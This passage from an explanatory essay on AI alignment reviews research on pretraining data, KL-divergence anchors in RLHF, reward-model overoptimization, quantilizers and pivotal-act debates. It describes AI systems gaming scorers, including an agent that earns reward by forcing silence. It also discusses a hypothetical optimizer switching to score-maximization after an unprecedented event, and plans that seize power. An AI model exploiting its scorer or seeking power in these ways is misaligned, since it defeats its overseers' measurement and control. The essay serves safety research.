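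Human text therefore seems to supply the bad characters without readily making a model adopt them. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs connect an existing character to the role of assistant, but they can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the AI-written phrasing is responsible. Because the models' real training data isn't public, they searched a substitute, so the link between the documents and the characters is only a correlation.

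### Changing what a model reads about AI

A more direct test is to change the text before training the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the main training data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

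The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

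| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is mixed. Removing text about AI helped, but adding more bad examples had a small effect on one set of questions and none on the other. Random guessing would score 50%, so the models that scored 45% and 51% were both close to guessing. The benefit of good examples is much clearer, and it extended to questions that the documents didn't cover.

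The effect also persisted after further training as a chat assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only near the end of base training gave most of the benefit. The documents also lowered average performance on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

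Tice and colleagues note that their models are small, that they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, and that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. Still, the experiment suggests that human text is a starting point developers can improve, because their safest base model learned from ordinary human writing plus a small amount of AI-written text about how an AI system should behave. But the same kind of training did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned on narrowly unsafe data.

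## What does a limit on KL divergence guarantee, and when does it fail?

Even a safe base model gives little protection if the optimizer can move far from it. RLHF usually limits this movement with KL divergence. If the base model gives an output zero probability, any finite limit keeps that probability at zero, because producing the output even occasionally would make the divergence infinite.

A limit on total variation distance works differently. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the expected score. This holds even if the base is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person who would never take those actions.

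But language models assign nearly all text a probability above zero, so in practice safety depends on how much more likely optimization can make a very rare output.

### A price and a budget

A developer can fix β, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, or set a limit on the divergence and adjust β to stay within it. The two approaches have different guarantees.

Suppose β is fixed and all scores lie between 0 and R. The best policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. The numerator is at most $e^{R/\beta}$, and $Z$ is at least 1 because it is an average of numbers that are all at least 1. Therefore

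$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\le e^{R/\beta}$$

This caps the density ratio, so Taylor's limit on hidden harm applies with $e^{R/\beta}$ in place of 1/q. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the base model. An output with a base probability of one in a billion stays below one in 45,000.

The true limit is often lower because all outputs share a fixed total probability. If base outputs score 0.5 on average, $Z$ is at least $e^5$, and the cap falls to about 148. But the cap rises steeply as the penalty weakens. Halving β to 0.05 squares the original cap, raising it to about 485 million. At that setting, if the scorer gave the one-in-a-billion output a score of 1 and everything else 0, the best policy would produce that output about a third of the time.

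A budget has no such cap, because it only limits an average. Suppose a disastrous output has base probability p, and a policy raises it to a while scaling down everything else in proportion. The divergence is

$$a\ln\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

For p = one in a billion and a = 0.7, the first term is 14.3 and the second is −0.4, for a total of 13.9 nats. A quantilizer with q = one in a million has nearly the same divergence, 13.8 nats, but can't raise the probability of the disaster above one in a thousand.

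| KL divergence | Highest probability of the disaster under a KL budget | Highest probability under a quantilizer with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6% | 3 in a billion |
| 4.6 nats | 25% | 1 in 10 million |
| 13.8 nats | 70% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20.7 nats | 100% | 100% |

Making the disaster rarer in the base model helps surprisingly little. If its base probability were one in a billion billion, a KL limit of 13.8 nats would still allow the optimized model to produce it 35% of the time, because the divergence needed to produce a rare output at a given rate grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

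These are worst cases, because an optimizer uses all its allowed divergence to make one output more likely only if that output scores far above everything else. In the example, if the disaster scores 1 and everything else scores 0, β would have to fall to about 0.046 for the disaster's probability to reach 70%. A developer who adjusts β automatically to reach a target divergence might not notice it falling that low.

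### Rare errors with no upper limit

The cap for a fixed β also disappears if scores have no maximum. The result then depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error is *light-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as with a normal distribution. It is *heavy-tailed* if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as we like. They construct a policy that raises the probability of scores above t to about c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score, however large t is. The KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, because the policy produces these high-scoring outputs less often and their probability under the base model doesn't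 fall fast enough to offset that.

For example, suppose the base model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 once in 100 outputs gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains at least as much with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, each policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

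They then show that the result applies to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text. They also prove that a small divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. So if the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a policy can have an enormous score, almost no divergence from the base model, and no more true value than the base model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

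Kwa and colleagues prove that this failure can be avoided when tails are light. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected true value without limit. An imperfect scorer is still a good guide in this case, because part of any very high score comes from true value.

Conditioning on a high score follows the same pattern. If the sum of two independent quantities is extremely large and one of them has a much heavier tail, that one probably accounts for nearly all of the total. So when the error is heavy-tailed, the expected true value approaches the base model's average as the required score rises. When the error is independent and its tail falls faster than any exponential, the expected true value rises without limit.

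Kwa and colleagues checked this with simulations that drew up to 65,536 samples and kept the one with the highest score. With normally distributed error, true value kept rising with the number of samples. With several kinds of heavy-tailed error, it usually rose at first, then began to fall after a hundred to a thousand samples. With the heaviest-tailed error they tried, selection never noticeably improved true value.

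They also trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a target divergence of 0.5 nats. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the text contained "the". Early in training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, it mostly repeated the word and scored above a billion.

The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary KL penalty, both score and divergence would more likely grow without limit, and true value might grow too. They are more worried about training with a fixed divergence target, where making exploits more extreme may raise the score more than keeping the rest of the output good.

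### Do real scorers have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 random strings, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The larger Starling 7B-alpha gave ambiguous results on random strings, but its scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2-chat also looked normally distributed.

Sampling can miss extremely rare cases, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was the string in the earlier example. Emitting it 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Selecting ordinary high-scoring texts would raise it far more at the same divergence.

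This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The independence assumption is the bigger problem, because Kwa and colleagues think real scorers violate it. In one of their examples, the scorer makes large errors on mediocre outputs and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre outputs.

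Dependence between error and quality may explain an older finding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one "gold" reward model to stand for true value and optimized policies against other, less reliable reward models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain approximately follows

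$$G(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where a and b depend on the scorer's size and training data. According to this formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence where it peaks. If a policy were at its best at 10 nats, it would be no better than the base model at 74. In these experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score didn't measurably improve.

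*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined how large the KL budget should be for a given number of human comparisons, since the best stopping point depends on how good the scorer is.

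How a policy reaches a given score may also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined training that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Each stage multiplies the weight of an output by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so k stages should have the same final optimum as one stage with a penalty of β/k. The proxy scores were similar, but true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. A formula for the optimum therefore can't fully predict the policy that real training produces.

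### When the anchor only predicts a person

The base model, used so far to represent human behaviour, is only a prediction of what people do. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to this prediction while behaving very differently from people.

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the *triangle inequality*, the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be very far from C. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. A policy that takes the action half of the time has a divergence of only 1.6 nats from the model.

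Training a base model on human data mainly penalizes it for giving too little probability to things people do. The penalty for spreading some probability over things people never do is very small. This does little harm when we sample from the model, but optimization may favor exactly those things.

Cohen and colleagues show that even a very careful predictor has this weakness. They consider an idealized Bayesian imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people act. It gives more weight to shorter programs and to those that have predicted well. One hypothesis is that people will go on behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some event that has never happened before, then start to maximize the score by any means available. Both make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can separate them, and the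 second is less likely only because its program is longer.

If the extra instructions take n bits, the second hypothesis has at least $2^{-n}$ times the weight of the first. A policy can therefore switch to maximizing the score while adding at most about n bits, or n × ln 2 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2, but the weights in its proof imply that it should multiply.) The n bits must cover descriptions of the event, the scorer and a target level of performance, plus a small constant for the search. If the instructions took 30 bits, the bound would be about 20.8 nats, and the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion, as in the earlier table.

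Imitating people uses none of the KL budget, so the optimizer can save all of it until a new event with a short description occurs. More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A future date can serve as the event, for example, and some future dates always have short descriptions.

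This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation is probably safe, because an imitator that only samples from its predictions would very rarely switch. An optimizer, however, can select the switch because switching scores well. The theorem becomes a safety problem if near-maximal scores are dangerous, for example because an AI system can best secure them by taking control of how people score it. The theorem also describes an imitator that no real computer could run. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure, so they tested part of the argument on a real model.

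### The silent teachers

In their experiment, an AI agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by the language model Mixtral, which was also the agent's base model. The agent received a score between 0 and 1 for how positive each student reply sounded, and each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, but the agent either ignored it after finding a high-scoring strategy or failed to learn at all. So they built the agent so that its divergence over a whole conversation couldn't exceed a fixed budget.

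With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a score of 0.5. Because silence takes very few tokens, the agent could collect many of these scores in one conversation. It switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence as reliably, but it used almost the whole budget trying to.

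Most of the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral came at the start. After a few empty messages, Mixtral predicted more, so continuing the pattern added very little. If a teacher behaved like this in one of every 22,000 human conversations, always imitating such a teacher would give a divergence of about 10 nats from human conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this behavior is even that common. So the agent probably differed more from people than its divergence from Mixtral suggests.

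GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations. It chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82% of the time.

The researchers then lengthened the conversations without changing the total divergence allowed, which lowered the divergence per token. Empty messages remained about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20. A low average per token is therefore poor evidence of safety. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, and an agent could use all 20 on a single change of behaviour near the beginning.

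The evidence comes from one base model, one task and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that hadn't learned to score well. Silence is a mild failure, and nothing in the experiment required an unprecedented event. But the experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can exploit simple behaviour to which a model assigns a low but nonzero probability.

### Stricter limits and their costs

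One remedy is to give scores a maximum, which restores the cap of $e^{R/\beta}$. This is harmless for some tasks, but Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose score is its profit. If we cut off extreme profits and losses, all losses beyond the cutoff get the same score, so the agent has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

Another option is to improve the scorer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on a scorer designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses needed no KL penalty, while those trained on an ordinary scorer did much worse without one. Optimization can still fail if it finds responses that the improved scorer overrates.

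We can also replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalize large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence prevents unbounded scores for some heavy-tailed scorers. The proof covers tails that fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive θ, but not tails like 1/t³.

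*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends limiting *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average ratio of new to original probabilities under the new policy, minus one. It grows much faster than KL when a policy favours something very rare. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99. Under a limit of 99, the one-in-a-billion disaster could reach a probability of about 0.03%, compared with 25% under the KL limit that matches the same quantilizer. Chi-squared limits also prevent unbounded gains from heavy-tailed errors if the errors have finite variance.

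Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to measure the situations a system reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can look very similar to the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that in such tasks, limits on actions alone can't, in general, guarantee anything about true value.

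Their own guarantee uses the correlation ρ between score and true value in the situations that the base policy visits. Write ΔS and ΔV for the policy's gains in average score and true value over the base policy, and σ for the standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For example, if ρ is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a gain of one standard deviation in score guarantees a gain of at least half a standard deviation in true value. If the right-hand side is negative, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

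They tested the idea on five tasks. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No anchor | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
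| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the chat assistant, penalizing situations adds nothing, because each response is a single action. In the other tasks, it usually helped more than replacing KL with chi-squared did. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, but a designer who can't measure true value would have to guess it. Penalizing situations also requires a second network to estimate how often the policy and the base policy reach each situation, because no formula gives this directly.

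In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) found that this approach can fail at every penalty strength. In four small simulated worlds, they compared a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the score, and a policy trained on true reward. They looked for a penalty strength that would rank the policy trained on true reward above the other two. They tried two divergences and two methods of turning learned values into a policy, with ten training runs for each world. In 9 of the 16 combinations of world, divergence and method, no strength worked in any run. The policy trained on true reward was so different from the safe one that a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

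Their alternative checks new experiences instead of limiting distance. The system predicts how it would behave after learning from an experience and after ignoring it, then rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to less future reward by its current estimate. This performed about as well as training on true reward in seven simulated tasks. But it needs initial data without exploits, and it won't reject an exploit to which the current estimate already assigns a high value.

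Cohen and colleagues propose handling imperfect prediction by anchoring to the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator considers every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among these hypotheses, the imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrator, and can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

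Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. People must also be available when the system asks for help. Cohen and colleagues expect such a tight anchor to limit what a superhuman system could achieve, even if the method worked. They describe their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best performance possible.

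## Is optimization that is weak enough to be safe too weak to be transformative?

Cohen and colleagues expected their tight anchor to give up some performance in return for safety. A more pessimistic view is that any anchor tight enough to be safe gives up nearly everything worth having. We can write the argument in four steps:

1. Transformative outcomes, meaning those large enough to change the course of a field, an economy or the risk from AI itself, are very rare in human data.
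2. Making a rare outcome likely requires strong selection.
3. Selection that strong can make rare harms more likely by the same factor.
4. So the guarantee of safety lapses at about the point where the large gains begin.

Step 2 is arithmetic. If an outcome has base probability p and a policy produces it with probability a, the policy must make some output that leads to it at least a/p times as likely. Step 3 follows from Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, which can multiply expected harm by up to 1/q. Step 1 is an empirical claim that depends on what counts as one output. One scientist's afternoon of work almost never changes a field, but a century of work by all scientists has changed many.

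### A cure and a catastrophe

Suppose we ask a base model for a plan to cure a disease that nobody can treat. One plan in a million would work, and one in a billion would cause a catastrophe. If the scorer recognizes working plans perfectly, a quantilizer with q set to one in a million always chooses a plan that works. As we saw for a one-in-a-billion disaster, this takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence and keeps the probability of a catastrophe at or below one in a thousand.

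That limit would be excellent if the catastrophe were an expensive failed drug trial, but terrible if it were human extinction, especially if we made many such choices. A thousand independent choices, each carrying that risk, would give a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

Step 4 is slightly too strong. The limit weakens in proportion to the selection and becomes useless only when q falls to the base probability of harm. In this example, cures are a thousand times more common than catastrophes, so q can be small enough to find a cure while the limit still gives some protection. But a developer wouldn't know how far q could fall before the limit became useless. To see even one catastrophic plan, they would typically have to sample about a billion plans and judge each of them correctly.

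The limit also describes the worst case, which may be far from the truth. Imagine a trillion plans from the base model. About a million would cure the disease and about a thousand would cause a catastrophe. Selecting for a cure leaves us with the million that work, so the risk depends on how many of the thousand catastrophic plans are among them. In symbols,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{success})=P(\text{harm})\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{harm})}{P(\text{success})}$$

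| Share of catastrophic plans that would also cure the disease | Risk of catastrophe after selecting for a cure |
|---|---|
| One in a million, the same as for other plans | 1 in a billion |
| One in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| One in ten | 1 in 10,000 |
| All of them | 1 in 1,000 |

If cures and catastrophes are independent, selecting for a cure adds no risk. Taylor's theorem holds either way, but anyone who claims that strong selection from human data would actually be dangerous must also assume that powerful plans and harmful plans overlap.

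A real scorer also makes mistakes, so the risk in practice depends on how many high-*scoring* plans are harmful. If one plan in a million is a real cure and ten others only look like cures to the scorer, a policy that selects whatever looks like a cure succeeds once in 11 attempts. Plans that mislead the people evaluating them may also be more harmful than average. Scoring errors are much less of a problem where software can check success exactly.

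Prompting complicates this because it is already a form of selection. Ryan Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a model like GPT-3 resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. This probability is usually tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. If one human document in 100 million began like our request for a cure, the prompt alone could make a harmful continuation 100 million times more likely than in human text generally. If we instead treat the prompted model as the base, as the example does, we need to know how safe people's plans are when they write in response to that request, and we have far fewer examples of those.

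### Do powerful plans tend to be harmful?

Some people who share Yudkowsky's outlook think that, for sufficiently ambitious tasks, the overlap between plans that work and plans that are dangerous is almost complete. One of them argued that a plan chosen at random from all those that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer) would very probably kill everyone. The task requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats, and people both use resources and pose a threat. On this view, the danger comes from the task, even if the system that made the plan has no hostile motive.

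A critic couldn't see why most successful plans would be lethal. He guessed that the claim rested on a counting argument, that if lethal plans are more likely to work, more small variations on them also work. He didn't think this was enough to establish the claim.

Even if the claim is true of random plans, human plans are very different. People who want to eradicate a disease usually apply for funding, run trials and negotiate with governments. The smallpox eradication campaign succeeded with vaccines and surveillance, without anyone taking over the world. The defender of the brain-emulation argument anticipated this objection. He thinks a model able to imitate people well enough to invent brain emulation would probably be an alien optimizer that is good at imitation, rather than something like a person. That is a reason to distrust the trained model, but it doesn't show that harmful plans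 are common among the successful plans that people would make.

The general form of the argument is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, including power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) analyses this idea with decision theory and concludes that it contains some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, a laboratory gives more power than an army to someone who wants to cure a disease, but less to someone who wants to conquer a country. Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

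This suggests that the overlap depends on the task. It may be small for a plan to cure one disease and large for a plan to control all the world's computers.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it. In the paper's example, money is useful for many goals, but plenty of people who could use more of it make little effort to get it. A model that imitates people would presumably leave many useful but ruthless steps out of its plans too. This argument weakens as selection gets stronger, because the scorer will favour the few human plans that include ruthless steps if those plans work better.

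Overlap can also arise without a plan that involves seeking power. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post by Adam Jermyn, points out that selecting for better outputs also selects for more capable authors, just as prompting for a brilliant biologist does. The model might imitate someone more capable than anyone now alive.

To add this to the example with invented numbers, suppose one plan in 100,000 comes from an exceptionally capable planner, and no one else's plans cause cures or catastrophes. One in ten of the capable planner's plans cures the disease, and one in 10,000 causes a catastrophe. The overall rates are still one in a million for cures and one in a billion for catastrophes. But every cure now comes from the capable planner, so selecting for a cure raises the risk of catastrophe to one in 10,000. That is 100,000 times higher than if cures and catastrophes were independent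 across all plans, even though they are independent among the capable planner's own plans.

This seems the most convincing reason to expect overlap, because it requires only that the ability to do great good often comes with the ability to do great harm. If some capable planners are much more careful than others, though, choosing the careful ones would lower the risk without making success less likely.

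### A quantilizer's gains and costs

Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because a person is unlikely to do either. Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it had already accepted that avoiding extreme strategies would reduce the benefits of very capable AI systems along with the risks.

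This claim is correct about the guarantee, but whether it holds for the actual danger again depends on how much what the quantilizer selects for overlaps with harm. A quantilizer that selects for something unrelated to harm gains power at no extra risk. Jermyn gives a reason to expect overlap but doesn't estimate how large it is.

Jermyn also thinks quantilizing takes too much computing power. Each halving of q adds one bit of selection and doubles the number of samples needed. A million samples give about 20 bits, and ten more bits would require a billion samples. He suspects that developers would get more from the same computing power by training a bigger model for longer.

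A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't learn from human data, on tasks where human behaviour is safe and success doesn't require much filtering. Nobody, the commenter said, proposed them as a way to make generative models safer. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves out tasks that require a lot of filtering, and the argument about transformative outcomes concerns those tasks. The commenter also suggested reducing the computation per request by training a second model on the selected outputs, so that the developer generates the million samples during training instead of at every request.

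Taylor proposed what MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization as a possible way around the trade-off. The designer requires the quantilizer to have little effect in a restricted domain, rather than little effect overall. For example, we might want a large effect on cancer but almost none on the world's computer networks. According to MIRI, this might give us more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. Jermyn wrote that he couldn't follow the argument because the resulting algorithm looked to him like an ordinary quantilizer, and he asked readers to explain it.

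### Twenty bits of perfect optimization

Another critic of quantilizers made the stronger claim that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. If q is one in a million, the optimizer would have about 20 bits, enough to choose one message from a list of a million.

The first half of his proof uses a fixed list of strategies that a computer program draws from the base distribution in a random-looking order. The first five million entries almost certainly include a strategy from the top millionth. An optimizer can specify this strategy by its position on the list, which takes a little over 20 bits, plus a constant number of bits to describe the list. So the optimizer can do at least as well as a typical choice by the quantilizer.

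For the other half, the best strategy that 20 bits can describe has a base probability of roughly one in a million if the base distribution favours short descriptions. A quantilizer with q no larger than this probability can only choose strategies that score at least as well. The critic concluded that quantilizers had failed as a safety proposal, because MIRI had already considered controlling AI systems by restricting their inputs and outputs and wasn't satisfied.

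The second half doesn't carry over to human data. A short program might tell a computer to copy itself to every machine it can reach, but the base probability of a person doing this could be far below one in a million. With a human base, the list in the first half consists of things people might do, so the optimizer can pick the best of several million human plans. This is much less alarming than picking the best of all short programs.

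So the equivalence correctly measures the amount of selection, but the danger also depends on the base distribution, as it did for Turner and Tadepalli's quantilizers. The critic's result is still a useful warning against calling a quantilizer a mild or lazy optimizer, because the best of several million human plans could be very powerful.

### Does the first system need to do something enormous?

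How much selection we need depends on what we want the AI system to achieve. Yudkowsky set a very high standard in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He argued that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI system must use it for a *pivotal act*, an act that prevents everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and says it slightly overstates how powerful the AI would need to be.

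Yudkowsky thinks a safe but weak system doesn't help, because building it won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He also claims that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. If people knew of one, they could carry it out now, without AI. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. The AI would therefore have to think of a plan that people couldn't, and they wouldn't be able to foresee all of the plan's consequences.

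If he is right, a suitable plan has a base probability close to zero, so finding one would take far more than 13.8 nats. The overlap premise is also strongest here, because an AI system that could destroy every GPU in the world would have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive in that situation.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, rejects the standard in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that AI systems could reduce the risk through many contributions, none of them decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that a dangerous system would otherwise exploit to grow quickly. He also thinks that a developer with enough power to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order. He expects governments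 to correctly see this as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. Persuading governments to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

In a related discussion, a sceptic of pivotal acts challenged readers to name one from the past three billion years. A defender answered that the present is different because AI will destroy the world by default and no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate action.

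The defender's reply is convincing only to someone who already accepts that AI destroys the world by default. Even then, it leaves open whether small contributions could add up to enough. Yudkowsky's standard also applies only to preventing an AI catastrophe. An AI system that cured several major diseases would be transformative even if it did nothing to prevent one.

### More work instead of stronger selection

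Christiano's post also contains a reply to step 2. He argues that AI systems have "huge structural advantages", such as high speed and low cost, that could let them transform the world well before they understand most of it better than people do. If so, a rare outcome might take a very large amount of ordinary work rather than one extraordinary output.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model that works like a competent researcher, but ten times as fast. In one year, the copies would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, with no selection beyond imitation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's list proposed something similar, a textbook on AI alignment like one that ten mathematicians as good as Terence Tao might write in 20 years. Current experts would check it. A hundred copies working 20 times as fast as a person could do those 200 person-years of work in about five weeks, if they could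 work at Tao's level.

Yudkowsky's position gives this idea some support. He says people could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries. He also thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let us build an aligned superintelligence within six months. But he regards the retries as essential. Faster researchers get more time to think, but they don't get a second chance if a dangerous system kills everyone. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he thinks researchers can learn a lot beforehand, for example by studying toy models of alignment failures.

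Doing more work doesn't automatically avoid the trade-off between gains and harms. If we carried out a million unselected plans from the earlier example, we would expect one cure and 0.001 catastrophes, the same ratio as in the quantilizer's worst case. If cures and catastrophes were independent, selecting one working plan in advance would be much safer, with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe. But carrying out many ordinary plans doesn't rely on a scorer, and people can stop when the early attempts go wrong.

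Researchers discard most of their ideas on paper, try a few on a small scale and ask colleagues to find mistakes. A model that imitates this whole process also imitates the filtering. So the base probability of finding a cure may be far higher for a long research programme than for a single plan, and far less additional selection may be needed.

#### Limits on speed

Research also involves waiting for experiments. A commenter on another summary of the case for AI risk said that an AI system might propose thousands of materials that might superconduct, or conduct electricity without resistance, at high temperatures, but somebody would have to make and test them. Others replied that existing data contain discoveries people have missed. AlphaFold, for instance, learned to predict the shapes of proteins largely from data scientists had already collected.

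If thinking takes up 80% of a project's time and experiments take up 20%, making the thinking ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of about 3.6. Even instantaneous thinking would speed it up only fivefold. The limit could be much higher in mathematics or software, where experiments can be quick.

For the same reason, the fact that AI does a large share of the work is weak evidence that progress is faster. An AI system could write most of a laboratory's code while experiments, computing time and human decisions still limit how fast the research goes. Even clear evidence of faster progress wouldn't show that *weak* selection is enough, because developers now train their most capable models extensively on tests and other scores. A fair test of Christiano's reply as a defence of anchoring would require a system that does transformative work while staying close to how human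 researchers behave.

#### How long does human-level work stay human-level?

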